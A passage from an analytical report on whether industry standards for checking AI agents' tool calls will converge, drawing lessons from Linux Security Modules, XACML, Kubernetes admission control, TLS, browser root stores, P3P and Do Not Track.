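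A supplier can also shape a standard by bringing a draft. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that companies and consultancies supplied over half of the members it could identify on the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has long experience in standard-setting, explained that committees often begin without a draft and invite participants to submit text. He said a company that already has an internal policy can "set the frame", and the closer the standard is to that policy, the more easily the company can comply. The European Commission replied that industry has a majority because the standards are so technical, and that civil society has more experts here than in other safety work. The committee is not writing rules for agents' tool calls, but a baseline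 for those calls would also need a first draft, and the largest suppliers have policies ready. Resilient Cyber urges companies to join AARM's work for much the same reason, warning that those who wait will face "a standard they had no hand in defining".

A supplier may be able to capture a standard without controlling its text. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, draws a parallel with Android. Android's core is open source, but phone makers that wanted any of Google's apps had to preinstall all of them and make some Google services the default. OpenAI and Google now offer to run a customer's whole agent on their own servers, where the supplier's built-in tools can respond quickly, while an outside MCP tool needs a round trip across the network.

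Under this arrangement, the supplier running the agent also controls the points inside it where calls can be intercepted and checked against an action policy. A customer could still check calls to its own tools, but could check calls to the supplier's built-in tools only if the supplier provided a hook.

Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, views such success more favourably. He cites Kubernetes, the open-source system for running software across many servers, as evidence that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". Asimov's Addendum itself reports some sharing between rivals. After OpenAI added features to its own software for connecting apps to ChatGPT, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and another project proposed an extension to bring app interfaces into MCP. Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, accepts that companies use standards strategically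 and sometimes behave badly. But he argues that the culture and procedures of the IETF and W3C, the web's main standards body, strongly favour cooperation. His argument doesn't cover ACS, which Microsoft develops outside both bodies.

Other critics want governments involved. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for AI. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that purely technical standards would solve companies' problem of differing national regulations while letting governments appear to act. The think tank, which lists Google and Meta among its donors, wants governments and civil society to take part and the rules to be enforceable.

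If the critics are right, by 2031 the leading policy standard will work best in its sponsors' own products, and its maintainers will have rejected changes that would help customers leave. The critics would be wrong if small vendors passed the same tests with equal access to the hooks, and if outsiders sometimes won disputes against the sponsors.

### Where the views are compatible

Much of this could be true at once, since large suppliers could write a common interface while companies keep writing their own rules behind it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes agent standards as a stack of complementary layers instead of a contest with one winner. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, likewise finds less direct duplication between standards groups than one might expect. One group she describes works on publishers'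 preferences about AI use of their content, and another works on the separate problem of proving the identity of automated visitors to websites. Standards for action policy overlap more, because ACS and AuthZEN both define the question that goes to the policy engine and the answers it may return.

Someone can also be cautious and still support a small standard. Farrell agreed with Trammell that the IETF's scope could be smaller. Eliot Lear warned that frameworks often go unused, but he thought one or two working building blocks would still be worth having.

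The views still conflict on two points. The first is whether a baseline will spread among organisations with different needs, so full convergence and purely local rules cannot both be right. The second is delay, which gives engineers time to learn but also gives popular products time to become the default.

### Five points on which the views part

Thaler and Aboba wrote their review for the Internet Architecture Board, which guides the IETF's long-term technical direction. They compared eight cases, including the web's HTTP, the internet's basic addressing protocol IPv4, and Wi-Fi encryption. They found that protocols were most likely to succeed early if they met a real need and early adopters gained something before everyone else joined. Technical quality mattered much less. IPv4 beat its rival IPX, whose initial design was arguably better, and many people attribute this to IPv4's freely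 available code.

An open process for maintaining a protocol mattered only after the protocol had succeeded. A standard that a few companies control could therefore spread quickly, and its success would not answer the critics' concerns. The review covers protocols, so it is a better guide to interfaces than to baselines, but the four views still disagree on five points drawn from its success factors and closing questions.

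1. Which layer converges? Thaler and Aboba recommend narrowing a protocol's purpose to where success is easiest. Multicast, which sends one stream of data to many receivers, did far better within single network links than between separately run networks. In the same way, a common interception point could succeed even if a common baseline fails. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* observes that standards for recording an agent's activity cannot yet identify which business policy applied to it, so some of the groundwork for shared rules is missing.

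2. Who can compel adoption? Less compulsion is necessary when the organisation that does the work also gets the benefit. A company that adds ACS to its own agents gains a control at once. COAZ asks a tool's developer to write mappings, although much of the benefit goes to customers' security teams. Multicast between networks had the same weakness, since network operators had to upgrade equipment mainly for the benefit of applications. Designs of this kind may need a gatekeeper, a party whose refusal shuts others out, such as a browser that rejects a website's certificate.

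3. Do rivals gain by sharing? In Thaler and Aboba's account, a protocol does best when every organisation that has to change comes out ahead. A vendor that adopts a common format saves on custom integrations but makes it easier for its customers to leave. Okta and SailPoint, which both sell software for managing identities and access, have publicly backed AuthZEN's new drafts. Believers in full convergence can take this as a sign that rivals see a shared gain. The critics would want to know whether either company also lets customers take their rules elsewhere.

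4. What do large buyers and regulators add? The review asks whether prominent customers are ready to deploy a protocol, and notes that governments can require a technology or pay for it, as Japan did with IPv6, the successor to IPv4. In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to foster "industry-led technical standards", which leaves the drafting largely to suppliers. Brookings wants governments to oversee the process and enforce the result. A buyer or regulator that merely asks for compliance with some standard strengthens whichever one suppliers prefer, while one that specifies what an agent must not do also influences the rules.

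5. Is the subject settled enough? Where nobody knows whether a protocol will succeed, Thaler and Aboba suggest asking, "should the market decide first?" This is close to Farrell's advice to wait for a working example. Their cases also show that early popularity says little about safety. WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, used its cipher badly but spread anyway, because it had no competitor and each network could turn it on alone. Attackers often take an interest in a protocol only once many people use it. Wi-Fi survived WEP's flaws because its wider standard had room for a replacement, so an early agent standard would be less risky if its authors left similar room for change.

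## Whether the rules converge or only the place where they are checked

In 2001, well before AI agents, Linux developers had to decide whether to adopt one security model or only common interception points where several models could run their checks. Two years later an industry consortium approved XACML, a complete standard language for writing access rules. Kubernetes developers have since tried both built-in rules and hooks for outside policy engines. Common interception points lasted in Linux and Kubernetes, but few applications adopted XACML. Of the three projects, only Kubernetes produced a baseline set of rules, and it covers a narrow subject.

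### Linux shared the hooks and left the model open

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls programs' access to files, memory and the network. In 2001 Linux relied mainly on discretionary access control, under which a file's owner decides who may read or change it. Several projects had built stricter controls, including Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) from the US National Security Agency. Many were patches to the kernel, so anyone who used them had to run a modified version.

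The agency presented SELinux at a summit of kernel developers that year and argued for support in the main kernel. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, seemed to accept the need but preferred a framework into which any project could load its own module, so that he would not have to choose between the projects. *Linux Security Module Framework*, a companion paper, adds that he lacked expertise in sophisticated security policy. He set three conditions. Switching security models should require only loading a different module, the framework should be simple and efficient, and Linux's existing scheme for dividing up an administrator's powers should work as an optional module.

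The resulting framework, Linux Security Modules (LSM), consists mostly of hooks in the kernel's code. When a program tries to create a directory, the kernel first finds the parent directory and runs its ordinary permission checks. If those pass, it calls a hook, which gives the security module the parent directory, the new name and the requested permissions. If the module returns an error, the operation stops. Otherwise the kernel creates the directory and calls a second hook, where the module can attach a label to it. Each check determines whether a subject may perform an operation on an object, which is close to the form of an AuthZEN request.

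LSM's hooks run after the kernel has worked out which object a name refers to. Checking system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, would have been easier because a module can intercept them without any change to the kernel. But at that stage a file is only a name, and an attacker may be able to make the name refer to a different file between the check and the access.

The developers kept the framework small by leaving out features that some projects wanted. In most cases a module can only add restrictions to the kernel's own, because letting it override the kernel's refusals would have needed many more hooks. Each important object has a blank field for security labels, which the module fills in and the kernel never interprets. If an administrator loads two modules, the first decides when to call the second and how to combine their results, since no general method exists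 for merging arbitrary policies.

Wright and colleagues measured how much the hooks slowed the system. Compiling the kernel took at most 0.3% longer. A web server handled about 5% fewer connections per second on one processor and 7% fewer on two, mainly because of hooks in the network code. With SELinux loaded, the reductions were about 16% and 21%. Most of the slowdown therefore came from the policy, and users who did not want SELinux could avoid that part.

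In October 2007 SELinux was still the only module in the main kernel that used the hooks, and some developers wanted to remove them. In an exchange archived by LWN, a Linux news site, James Morris warned that accepting a second module, Smack, would lock the kernel into the interface. Stephen Smalley, who had worked on both SELinux and LSM, argued that the hooks encouraged people to write their own modules instead of working towards a common design, and that users made poor choices as a result.

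Torvalds (2007) refused to remove the Linux Security Modules (LSM) hooks from the kernel. He was willing to choose a scheduler, the code that shares out processor time, because its performance can be measured, but security experts were still arguing about whether to identify a file by its path or by the kernel's internal record of it. If they had agreed on the basis of hard data, he wrote, "LSM wouldn't have been needed in the first place". The University of Illinois' *MP 4*, a 2021 course assignment, lists AppArmor, which uses paths, among the modules accepted into the main kernel.

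Linux is good evidence that a common interception point can survive a dispute about rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules could never have converged because, as Smalley complained, the hooks removed much of the pressure to agree. Torvalds could also decide for everyone who used the main kernel, and nobody has that authority over agent frameworks.

### XACML had a language but few places to use it

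OASIS, an industry standards consortium, approved the Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) in February 2003 and called it a "universal language for authorization policy" (OASIS, 2003). Business applications usually kept permissions in their own databases. With XACML, a company could write its rules once, and every application could get decisions from the same policy engine.

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002) divides access control between several components. Suppose a bank clerk tries to open a customer's account. The policy enforcement point, the part of the application that can block the clerk, sends the request to a context handler, which collects facts about the clerk, the account and the circumstances and puts them into a standard form. The policy decision point, XACML's name for the policy engine, evaluates the bank's rules and returns an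 answer. It may attach an obligation, such as making a log entry, which the application must carry out.

XACML standardised both the policy language and the decision request. In *Widespread adoption seen for XACML specs* (Seeley, 2003), the analyst Ron Schmelzer predicted that the major vendors' web servers would include XACML within six months and that it would be widely used by early 2004.

Ten years later, Forrester's *XACML is dead* (2013) reported that large companies had written their own authorization engines instead. Few software vendors let an outside engine make authorization decisions, and most companies could not afford to rebuild old applications to allow it. When the engine refused a request, the application often could not find out why. Forrester also thought developers had turned to OAuth because it was simpler, although it did not do everything XACML did. Gartner, a rival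 analyst firm, disputed that XACML was dead, according to The Register's *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language* (2013).

*Authorization* (2013), a post on the blog The State of Me, describes the same failure from the buyer's side. The writer had been on Credit Suisse's technology research team, which had given seed funding to the XACML start-up Securent. According to the post, XACML at first had a format for rules but no standard way for an application to connect to a rules engine. An open programming interface followed in 2009. By then, few customers ran outside engines, so vendors of packaged software had little reason to support them, and customers had little reason to buy engines that their packaged software could not use. Many applications managed with simple permissions, and in-house systems were often good enough for the rest.

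He had wanted XACML to succeed, as had WSO2, a vendor that supports the language. WSO2's documentation, *Access Control*, also concedes that not many organisations have adopted it. Both agree with Forrester, so the low adoption is hard to dismiss as one analyst's opinion. The causes are less certain, because none of these accounts compares XACML with a simpler standard launched in the same conditions.

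Work on the language continues on a small scale. The committee had three voting members in January 2026, according to OASIS's *Minutes for 15 January 2026 TC meeting* (2026). A month later it published a draft of a successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which does not depend on XML, the verbose text format that XACML used. In *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML*, OASIS promises versions in the lighter formats JSON and YAML and a simpler policy structure.

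XACML's separation of enforcement from decision has lasted much better than its policy language, and both ACS and AuthZEN use that separation. Like AuthZEN, XACML had a standard decision request, but few applications sent one. COAZ could also fail for lack of adoption, since it relies on tool developers to write mappings that mainly benefit others. AuthZEN's core cannot be extended to help these developers because, as Jordan explains, the OpenID Foundation does not revise final specifications, so any shared names for agent actions would have to come from profiles such as COAZ.

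### Kubernetes checks every change at one server

Kubernetes runs containers, which package a program with the files it needs, across a group of servers called a cluster. Its smallest unit is the pod, which holds one or more containers. People and automated controllers create pods by sending requests to a central program, the API server. In a survey of 628 IT professionals, 82% worked at organisations running Kubernetes in production, according to Cloud Native Now's *CNCF Survey Surfaces Widespread Adoption of Kubernetes Clusters*. The survey was for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes, so its respondents may be keener on such tools than most IT professionals.

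The Kubernetes documentation describes how the API server handles a request to create, change or delete something:

1. The server identifies the sender and checks that the sender has permission for this type of operation.
2. Mutating admission controllers may alter the request, for example by filling in a missing setting. If one of them changes it, the server may consult earlier ones again.
3. Validating admission controllers inspect the resulting version, which they cannot alter.
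4. If no controller has refused, the server stores the object and the cluster acts on it. One refusal at either stage ends the request.

*PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* (Sable, 2021) explains that the permission check in the first step determines whether someone may create a pod but ignores the pod's settings. An access token for sending email has the same weakness. Unlike this check, admission control can distinguish a pod that runs a simple web server from one that gives its creator full control of the machine underneath.

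Kubernetes 1.0 was released in July 2015 with almost no way to restrict dangerous settings. Red Hat's OpenShift, a commercial product based on Kubernetes, already had a set of controls. Contributors spent nine months adapting these controls into PodSecurityPolicy, which they added to the Kubernetes code in 2016. Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022) describes four faults in the design.

Kubernetes' PodSecurityPolicy made it easy for administrators to grant more permissions than they intended, because a pod could run if either its creator or the account it ran under had the right to use a policy that allowed it. The feature also blocked every pod that no policy allowed and had no trial mode, so administrators had to write policies for all existing software before switching it on, without being able to see what would break. Requests for niche uses had made the feature inconsistent, and anyone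 writing a policy had to understand Linux security in some detail.

Fixing these faults would have broken existing policies, so the developers deprecated PodSecurityPolicy in version 1.21 (April 2021) and removed it in version 1.25 (August 2022). Google Cloud's *PodSecurityPolicy deprecation* told customers of its managed Kubernetes service to disable the feature before upgrading.

Most users had turned out to need only two or three policies, so the developers defined three Pod Security Standards and built in a simple controller to enforce them. Privileged allows everything, Baseline blocks the best-known dangers while allowing a pod's default settings, and Restricted follows stricter security practice. An administrator chooses a level for each namespace, a named division of the cluster. Because outside policy engines already handled unusual needs, Sable wrote that the built-in feature "doesn't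 need to be all things to all people".

The Pod Security Standards count against the view that only interfaces converge, because they are rules that come with Kubernetes and that any organisation can use. But conditions were unusually good for shared rules, because Kubernetes itself defines the settings they restrict, and a container with full control of its server is dangerous in any company. Whether an agent may email outsiders depends much more on the business. The closest match for agents would be a rule about technical access, such as whether an agent may run commands as the machine's administrator. The standards' availability is also weak evidence that companies restrict anything, since a company can choose the Privileged level, which blocks nothing.

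### Rival policy engines at the same interception point

At first, admission controllers had to be part of the API server's code. Kubernetes 1.9 moved admission webhooks into beta. These let the server send a request to an outside program and wait for its answer, so any company or project could supply the policy engine. Kubernetes' *Extensible Admission is Beta* (2018) explains that administrators choose whether the server allows or blocks the request if that program does not respond.

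Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine that runs the language Rego, came from the start-up Styra. CNCF accepted it into the sandbox, its programme for early projects, in March 2018 (CNCF, 2018). OPA moved to the incubating level a year later and to the highest level, graduated, in February 2021. By then it had maintainers from Google, Microsoft, VMware and Styra, and Goldman Sachs, Netflix, Pinterest and T-Mobile used it in production, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021). In a survey of OPA users from more than 150 organisations, 91% were using it at some stage from testing to production, and more than half had at least two uses for it. Because the survey covered OPA's own users, these figures don't measure how common it was. In a separate Red Hat study, cited in Cloud Native Now's *The State of Policy Management In Kubernetes*,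 32% of developers used OPA to help secure Kubernetes.

Gatekeeper connects OPA to Kubernetes' admission stage. Its main rival there, Kyverno, came from Nirmata and joined CNCF in November 2020. Kyverno appealed to administrators because they could write rules in YAML, the format they already used to configure Kubernetes, without learning Rego. In March 2026 it graduated, reaching the foundation's highest level five years after OPA. In CNCF's *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026), a LinkedIn engineer reports that the company uses Kyverno across more than 230 clusters with over 500,000 servers, and that it handled more than 20,000 requests a minute under stress.

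Kubernetes then added a third option, policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL) that run inside the API server. Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* presents them as an alternative to webhooks, and they remove the need to keep an outside program running. A rule against privileged containers, which have almost full control of their server, could look like this in Rego:

```rego
package pods

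deny contains "privileged container" if {
    some c in input.request.object.spec.containers
    c.securityContext.privileged
}
```

In a built-in policy, the same rule in CEL could be:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: >-
    object.spec.containers.all(c,
      !(has(c.securityContext) &&
        has(c.securityContext.privileged) &&
        c.securityContext.privileged))
```

The notation differs, but both rules read the field `securityContext.privileged` from the same list of containers. Both also miss containers that run before the main ones start, because Kubernetes lists those in a separate field. A company that changed engines would have to translate the rule but not learn how each supplier describes a container. It would have to learn how each supplier describes an email to translate the email rule, because email tools have no such common fields.

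The policy languages have also moved closer together. By the time Kyverno graduated, its latest release had fully adopted CEL to fit the direction Kubernetes was taking. Kubernetes, the dominant platform, had built CEL into its own server, which gave Kyverno, a rival engine, a reason to adopt the language without requiring it to. Kyverno (2026) announced in April that it would deprecate its original policy format later in the year and urged users to migrate, which meant rewriting their existing policies. The convergence is incomplete, because OPA kept Rego.

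Amazon's Cedar is another rival. According to *XACML*, an anonymous reference page, Cedar and Rego have largely superseded XACML's policy language, while its architecture survives. The page gives no adoption figures for Cedar, so it is weak evidence of how widely the language is used.

The built-in policies also separate a rule from its local settings. Kubernetes' *KEP-3962*, the design for CEL policies that alter requests, puts the rule in one object and its parameters in another, and a third object specifies where the rule applies. The same arrangement would suit a baseline for agents in which companies share a rule but supply their own lists.

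A common interception point can also have gaps for years. Until Kubernetes 1.36, policies that administrators created through the API server were missing while a cluster started up, and anyone with enough privileges could delete them (Kubernetes, 2026). An experimental feature now lets the server load policies from files before it accepts any requests.

### What happened to OPA when its creators joined Apple

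On 20 August 2025 OPA's creators, Teemu Koponen, Tim Hinrichs and Torin Sandall, announced that they and many of their Styra colleagues had joined Apple. Apple already used OPA to control access to its cloud services. Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open* reported that Apple had hired the people without buying the company or its assets, although heise online's headline was *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent*.

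The move tested whether a foundation can protect a shared project when the company behind it loses key staff. The Open Policy Agent (OPA) founders told the community that the licence, governance and maintainers would stay the same, although some maintainers now worked for Apple. The founders also offered the project several of Styra's tools, including its commercial edition of OPA and a control plane, which distributes policies to many copies of OPA. Some respondents to the project's 2025 user survey had asked for a built-in control plane.

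Customers who had paid Styra for support were in a less certain position. Oso's *OPA maintainers join Apple; OSS community to maintain Styra Products* said Styra's commercial offering was being phased out and invited readers to consider Oso's own product. Oso had an obvious interest in saying so, but the founders' note also shows Styra handing its commercial edition to volunteers and other companies. Developers surveyed by CNCF (2026) still placed OPA in the "Adopt" category in March 2026, seven months after the move.

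Foundation hosting thus kept the code and its governance rules in place, though it could not guarantee a supplier. This was a fairly easy test, because Apple is a large user of OPA and does not sell a competing policy engine. A company that sold one might have reasons to slow the project after hiring its maintainers, even if the licence stayed the same.

### The layers that became common

The results for the five layers differ between the three cases.

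| Layer | Linux | XACML | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception point | Common hooks in the kernel | Each application had to add its own | Common admission stage in the API server |
| Decision request | Common hook arguments | Standard form, but few applications used it | Common request format |
| Policy language | Each module has its own | Standard language, but little used | Several; Kyverno has moved to CEL, OPA keeps Rego |
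| Names for actions and risks | Common objects and operations; labels differ | Some standard names, others local | Common names for resources and settings |
| Baseline | None | None | Three Pod Security Standards |

In Linux and Kubernetes, the same software runs the operation, pauses it for a check and defines the names. The kernel determines what counts as creating a directory, and Kubernetes determines what counts as a privileged container. XACML had no such platform, so it depended on each application's developers agreeing to add an enforcement point and describe the application's resources. This difference supports the view that interfaces converge more readily than rules, but only where one platform carries out the actions. The Pod Security Standards suggest that a small baseline of shared rules can follow once everyone uses the same names.

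### Whether agents have one interception point

Agents do not yet have an equivalent of the API server. Each coding agent or framework has its own hooks. ACS would give these hooks a common form but would not merge them into one place, so an agent built without the hook would not be checked.

An MCP gateway is a closer match, since it can check calls from many agents in one place. Kyverno's developers plan to support such gateways. But Jim Bugwadia, who helped create Kyverno, wrote in a November 2026 post for CNCF that agents also "run shells, install packages, read files, and open network connections". A command that an agent runs on an employee's laptop may never pass through the gateway.

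The operating system covers more of these actions. On a Linux computer, the kernel's hooks can check the files an agent's programs open and the connections they make. But like Aviatrix's firewall rules, the hooks could not tell an email to Ana from one to a colleague. A tool call includes her address, but the company can check it only if the agent uses a tool that the company can intercept. Companies may therefore need both the operating system to limit what an agent can reach and a check on tool calls to enforce rules about recipients and payments.

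The same division is appearing in Kubernetes. Widely used tools that verify the origin of containers work as admission webhooks, but in a July 2026 post for CNCF, Sascha Grunert describes verification through an interface on the servers that run the containers.

Agents also need checks on what they read, because what an agent has read affects which later actions are safe. Requests that only read data bypass Kubernetes' admission control, so a direct copy of its design would leave these checks out.

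Companies could find out how close they are to a single interception point by logging, for a month, every action that a gateway or framework hook checked, then comparing that log with the records of their mail servers, payment systems and file stores. Any agent action missing from the log bypassed the check. The existing tests of ACS and AuthZEN would not reveal such an action, because it never reached the policy engine. If few actions bypassed the check at many companies that use different products, including actions by tools that run on the AI supplier's own servers, agents would have something like an API server.

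A second test would show whether anything beyond the interception point had converged. Engineers could connect one policy engine to two competing agent products, have both attempt the same emails, payments and deletions, and compare the decision requests it receives. If one set of rules worked for both without a separate mapping for each product, agents would have common names for actions, as Kubernetes does. Otherwise, they would share only the place where the check happens.

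## Who can make others adopt a standard: the web's record

The maintainers of Linux and Kubernetes can build in a check that applies to everyone who uses the software. Nobody can do this for the whole web, where browsers, websites and security suppliers belong to separate companies. Yet nearly all websites now encrypt their traffic with one family of protocols, and a few browser makers can shut a certificate supplier out of the market. The same browser makers could not get websites to honour users' privacy settings. The main difference between the successes and the failures is whether a browser could check compliance itself and refuse those who fell short.

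### How SSL became TLS

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, developed Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) to encrypt traffic between a browser and a website. The first version it shipped, SSL 2.0 in 1995, had flaws. Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer competed with Netscape's browser, wrote its own revision, PCT, and supported it only in its own browser and server software. PCT fixed some of SSL 2.0's shortcomings, according to O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The SSL 3.0 Protocol*. But it annoyed the rest of the industry, which accused Microsoft of having no interest in working with standards bodies, according to O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*. Netscape did not want Microsoft to take over the protocol, so in 1996 it released SSL 3.0, a more thorough redesign.

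If each company had kept revising its own version, site operators would have had to support both or lose encrypted connections with some visitors. Consensus Development, which had written the reference software for SSL 3.0 under contract to Netscape, hosted a meeting between the two sides. Both agreed to back a single protocol, which the IETF would take over and develop in the open. As part of the deal, the negotiators made some changes to SSL 3.0 and renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) so that the IETF would not seem to be rubber-stamping Netscape's design.

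Tim Dierks and Christopher Allen of Consensus Development published a draft of TLS in March 1997. The IETF introduced TLS in January 1999, according to Entrust's *SSL vs. TLS* (2019). O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities* lists only a few differences from SSL 3.0, including a better method of detecting altered messages and a slightly different choice of ciphers. These changes still made the two protocols incompatible, so browsers supported both. They dropped the old versions only after researchers showed serious attacks in 2014 and 2016.

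Barbara Fox, who worked at Microsoft and so was not a neutral witness, wrote in *Internet TAO* (2002) that companies which accept an internet standard also accept "version control", an understanding that nobody will change the protocol outside the standards process. In her account, Netscape gave up this control over SSL despite being in a strong position to keep it. SSL had already defeated SET, a payment standard backed by Microsoft, IBM, Visa, Mastercard and Netscape itself. Fox argued that Netscape then had no financial reason to improve SSL, and that the protocol had stood still since 1996.

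Adoption has since resumed. *Security*, in HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, reports that use of TLS 1.3, the recommended version, is still growing and that 97.3% of home pages on mobile used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol.

Netscape and Microsoft settled voluntarily because both needed the same websites, and a new name made it easier for Microsoft to accept a rival's design. Microsoft's ACS and the AuthZEN API overlap in the answers a policy engine may give, and their sponsors could strike a similar bargain on those answers. They are under less pressure to do so, because an agent can send email under rules that only one company understands, whereas a browser and a website must use the same protocol to make an encrypted connection.

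### How browsers compel certificate authorities

An encrypted connection is of little use if an impostor is at the other end, so a website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular domain name. An organisation called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, known as a root store, and shows a warning instead of the site if the certificate does not trace back to an authority on the list. An authority missing from the main root stores therefore has very little to sell to public websites.

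The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and makers of browsers and similar software, sets the minimum rules for issuing certificates, called the Baseline Requirements. Under the voting rules given in its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a proposed change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so the issuers can block it. But they have no such power over a browser maker's decisions about its own root store. Browser makers require issuers to meet the Baseline Requirements to enter their root stores, and they can add conditions of their own.

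For Chrome, Google requires certificate authorities to keep separate root certificates for public websites. In *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), DigiCert warned customers that Chrome would drop three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026. Website certificates issued from those roots before that date would work until they expired.

A browser that receives a valid certificate cannot tell whether the domain's real owner requested it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, reduces this problem:

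1. The authority submits the details of a new certificate to one or more logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority normally places in the certificate.
3. The browser checks the timestamps and rejects a certificate that lacks them.
4. Domain owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The logs make it hard to use a wrongly issued certificate in secret, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one by mistake.

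Google relied on these timestamps when it dropped two authorities in 2025, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. Under Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of keeping it in Chrome's root store. The Stack reported that Google had seen a pattern of compliance failures and unmet commitments to improve. Starting with version 139, Chrome by default rejects certificates from the two authorities' affected roots with log timestamps after 31 July 2025, according to CyberInsider's *Google to drop trust for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock certificates in Chrome*. An authority could try to evade such a cut-off by backdating a certificate, but it would still need a log to supply a matching timestamp.

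Chunghwa lost Chrome's trust without having leaked a key. DIGITIMES reported that the company attributed the removal to missed policy deadlines, said it would stop issuing website certificates on 1 August 2025, and hoped to regain Chrome's trust by March 2026. A year earlier, according to DIGITIMES, a government authority that Chunghwa operates had misconfigured more than 6,450 certificates and could not revoke all of them within the five days that the Forum's rules allow. Chunghwa kept its place in the Forum and was among the 19 issuers that voted for CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) in July, so membership in the standards body does not guarantee a browser's trust.

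The removals did Google little harm. Chrome kept accepting older certificates, and companies could override the block on their own computers. A site that had used Chunghwa could get a certificate from a competitor, and its visitors would still see the same page. Dropping Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates free and automatically, would be far more disruptive. HTTP Archive found Let's Encrypt certificates on 52.6% of sites, so Chrome would show warnings on about half the web, and many users would change browsers or learn to ignore the warnings. Browser makers can therefore be much stricter with an authority that its customers can easily replace.

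### The vote for 47-day certificates

In April 2025 the Forum voted to shorten the life of website certificates. Apple proposed the change, and Google, Mozilla and the certificate authority Sectigo endorsed it. All four browser makers that voted were in favour, as were 25 certificate issuers. Five issuers abstained and none voted against it.

The maximum lifetime of a certificate fell from 398 days to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025). By then, a certificate authority will also have to recheck that the applicant controls the domain if its last check is more than ten days old. Zacharopoulos (2025) announced in *Results of Review Period* that the new rules became effective on 16 May 2025.

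The proposal's main argument was that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and those facts go out of date. A domain may change hands while the previous owner still holds a working certificate. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but then the browser has to learn of the revocation from an outside service, which may be slow or unreachable. Every browser can read an expiry date without contacting anyone, so Apple and its co-sponsors preferred relying on expiry to relying on revocation, which needs several parties to act in time.

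The issuers may have had reasons other than fear of the browser makers for not opposing the change. They had won some time, because the dates had slipped from the first version of the proposal, as Helme noted with regret in *Shorter certificates are coming*. Many websites had also already moved to short certificates, which Let's Encrypt and Google's own certificate authority had made easy by automating renewal. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* describes a crawl of the million most popular sites on 13 June 2026, which found that 77.4% of certificates lasted 90 days or less. The requirement will mostly affect the remaining sites, whose operators will have to replace certificates about eight times as often as under the old limit but have no voting category in the Forum.

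### Two privacy standards that browsers could not enforce

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. A website would publish its policy in a machine-readable form, and the browser would compare it with the user's preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the standard in 2002 after five years of work. Internet Explorer adopted it, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, blamed the poor adoption less on the technology than on a lack of incentives. Political pressure for online privacy had led companies to take part in the 1990s, but it had faded by the time the standard was ready.

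Internet Explorer did give websites one reason to take part. When a site sets a cookie, a small file that can identify a returning visitor, it may also send a compact policy, which summarises in short codes what the site does with the data. By default, Internet Explorer blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy or with an unsatisfactory one.

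For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues visited 55,636 web addresses, most of them from the stored records of a privacy search engine, and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. A program found invalid, missing or contradictory codes on 11,176 of those sites, or 34%. Some companies ran many sites with the same faulty policy, and the rate fell to 24% when the researchers counted by domain. Both figures are minimums, because the program could not check whether an error-free policy was true.

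Many of the errors were probably deliberate. Amazon's compact policy consisted of the made-up code `AMZN`, and in 2009 Facebook's was `HONK`. Internet Explorer checked only for combinations of codes that it considered bad, so it accepted made-up codes, and about 98% of the invalid policies kept their cookies from being blocked. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid policy to work around a problem with its browser. Leon and colleagues found that policy 2,756 times.

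Stricter software would have caught `HONK`, but not a false policy written in valid codes. A popular technical blog recommended another compact policy that passed every test in the study, and 4,360 sites used it. The researchers looked for the ordinary privacy policies of 30 of those sites and found 15, none of which properly matched the codes. A browser can make a site send a statement about its use of data, but it cannot check what happens to the data afterwards. Regulators could have investigated, but as of June 2012 they had taken no public enforcement action over P3P, and Cranor called P3P "a useless standard".

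Do Not Track was simpler. The browser added the line `DNT: 1` to each request to tell the site that the user preferred not to be tracked. Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers in 2011 and Google followed in November 2012, LWN reported, so this time the main browsers all took part. But sites could ignore the line without losing anything, and the advertising industry had little reason to give up the data.

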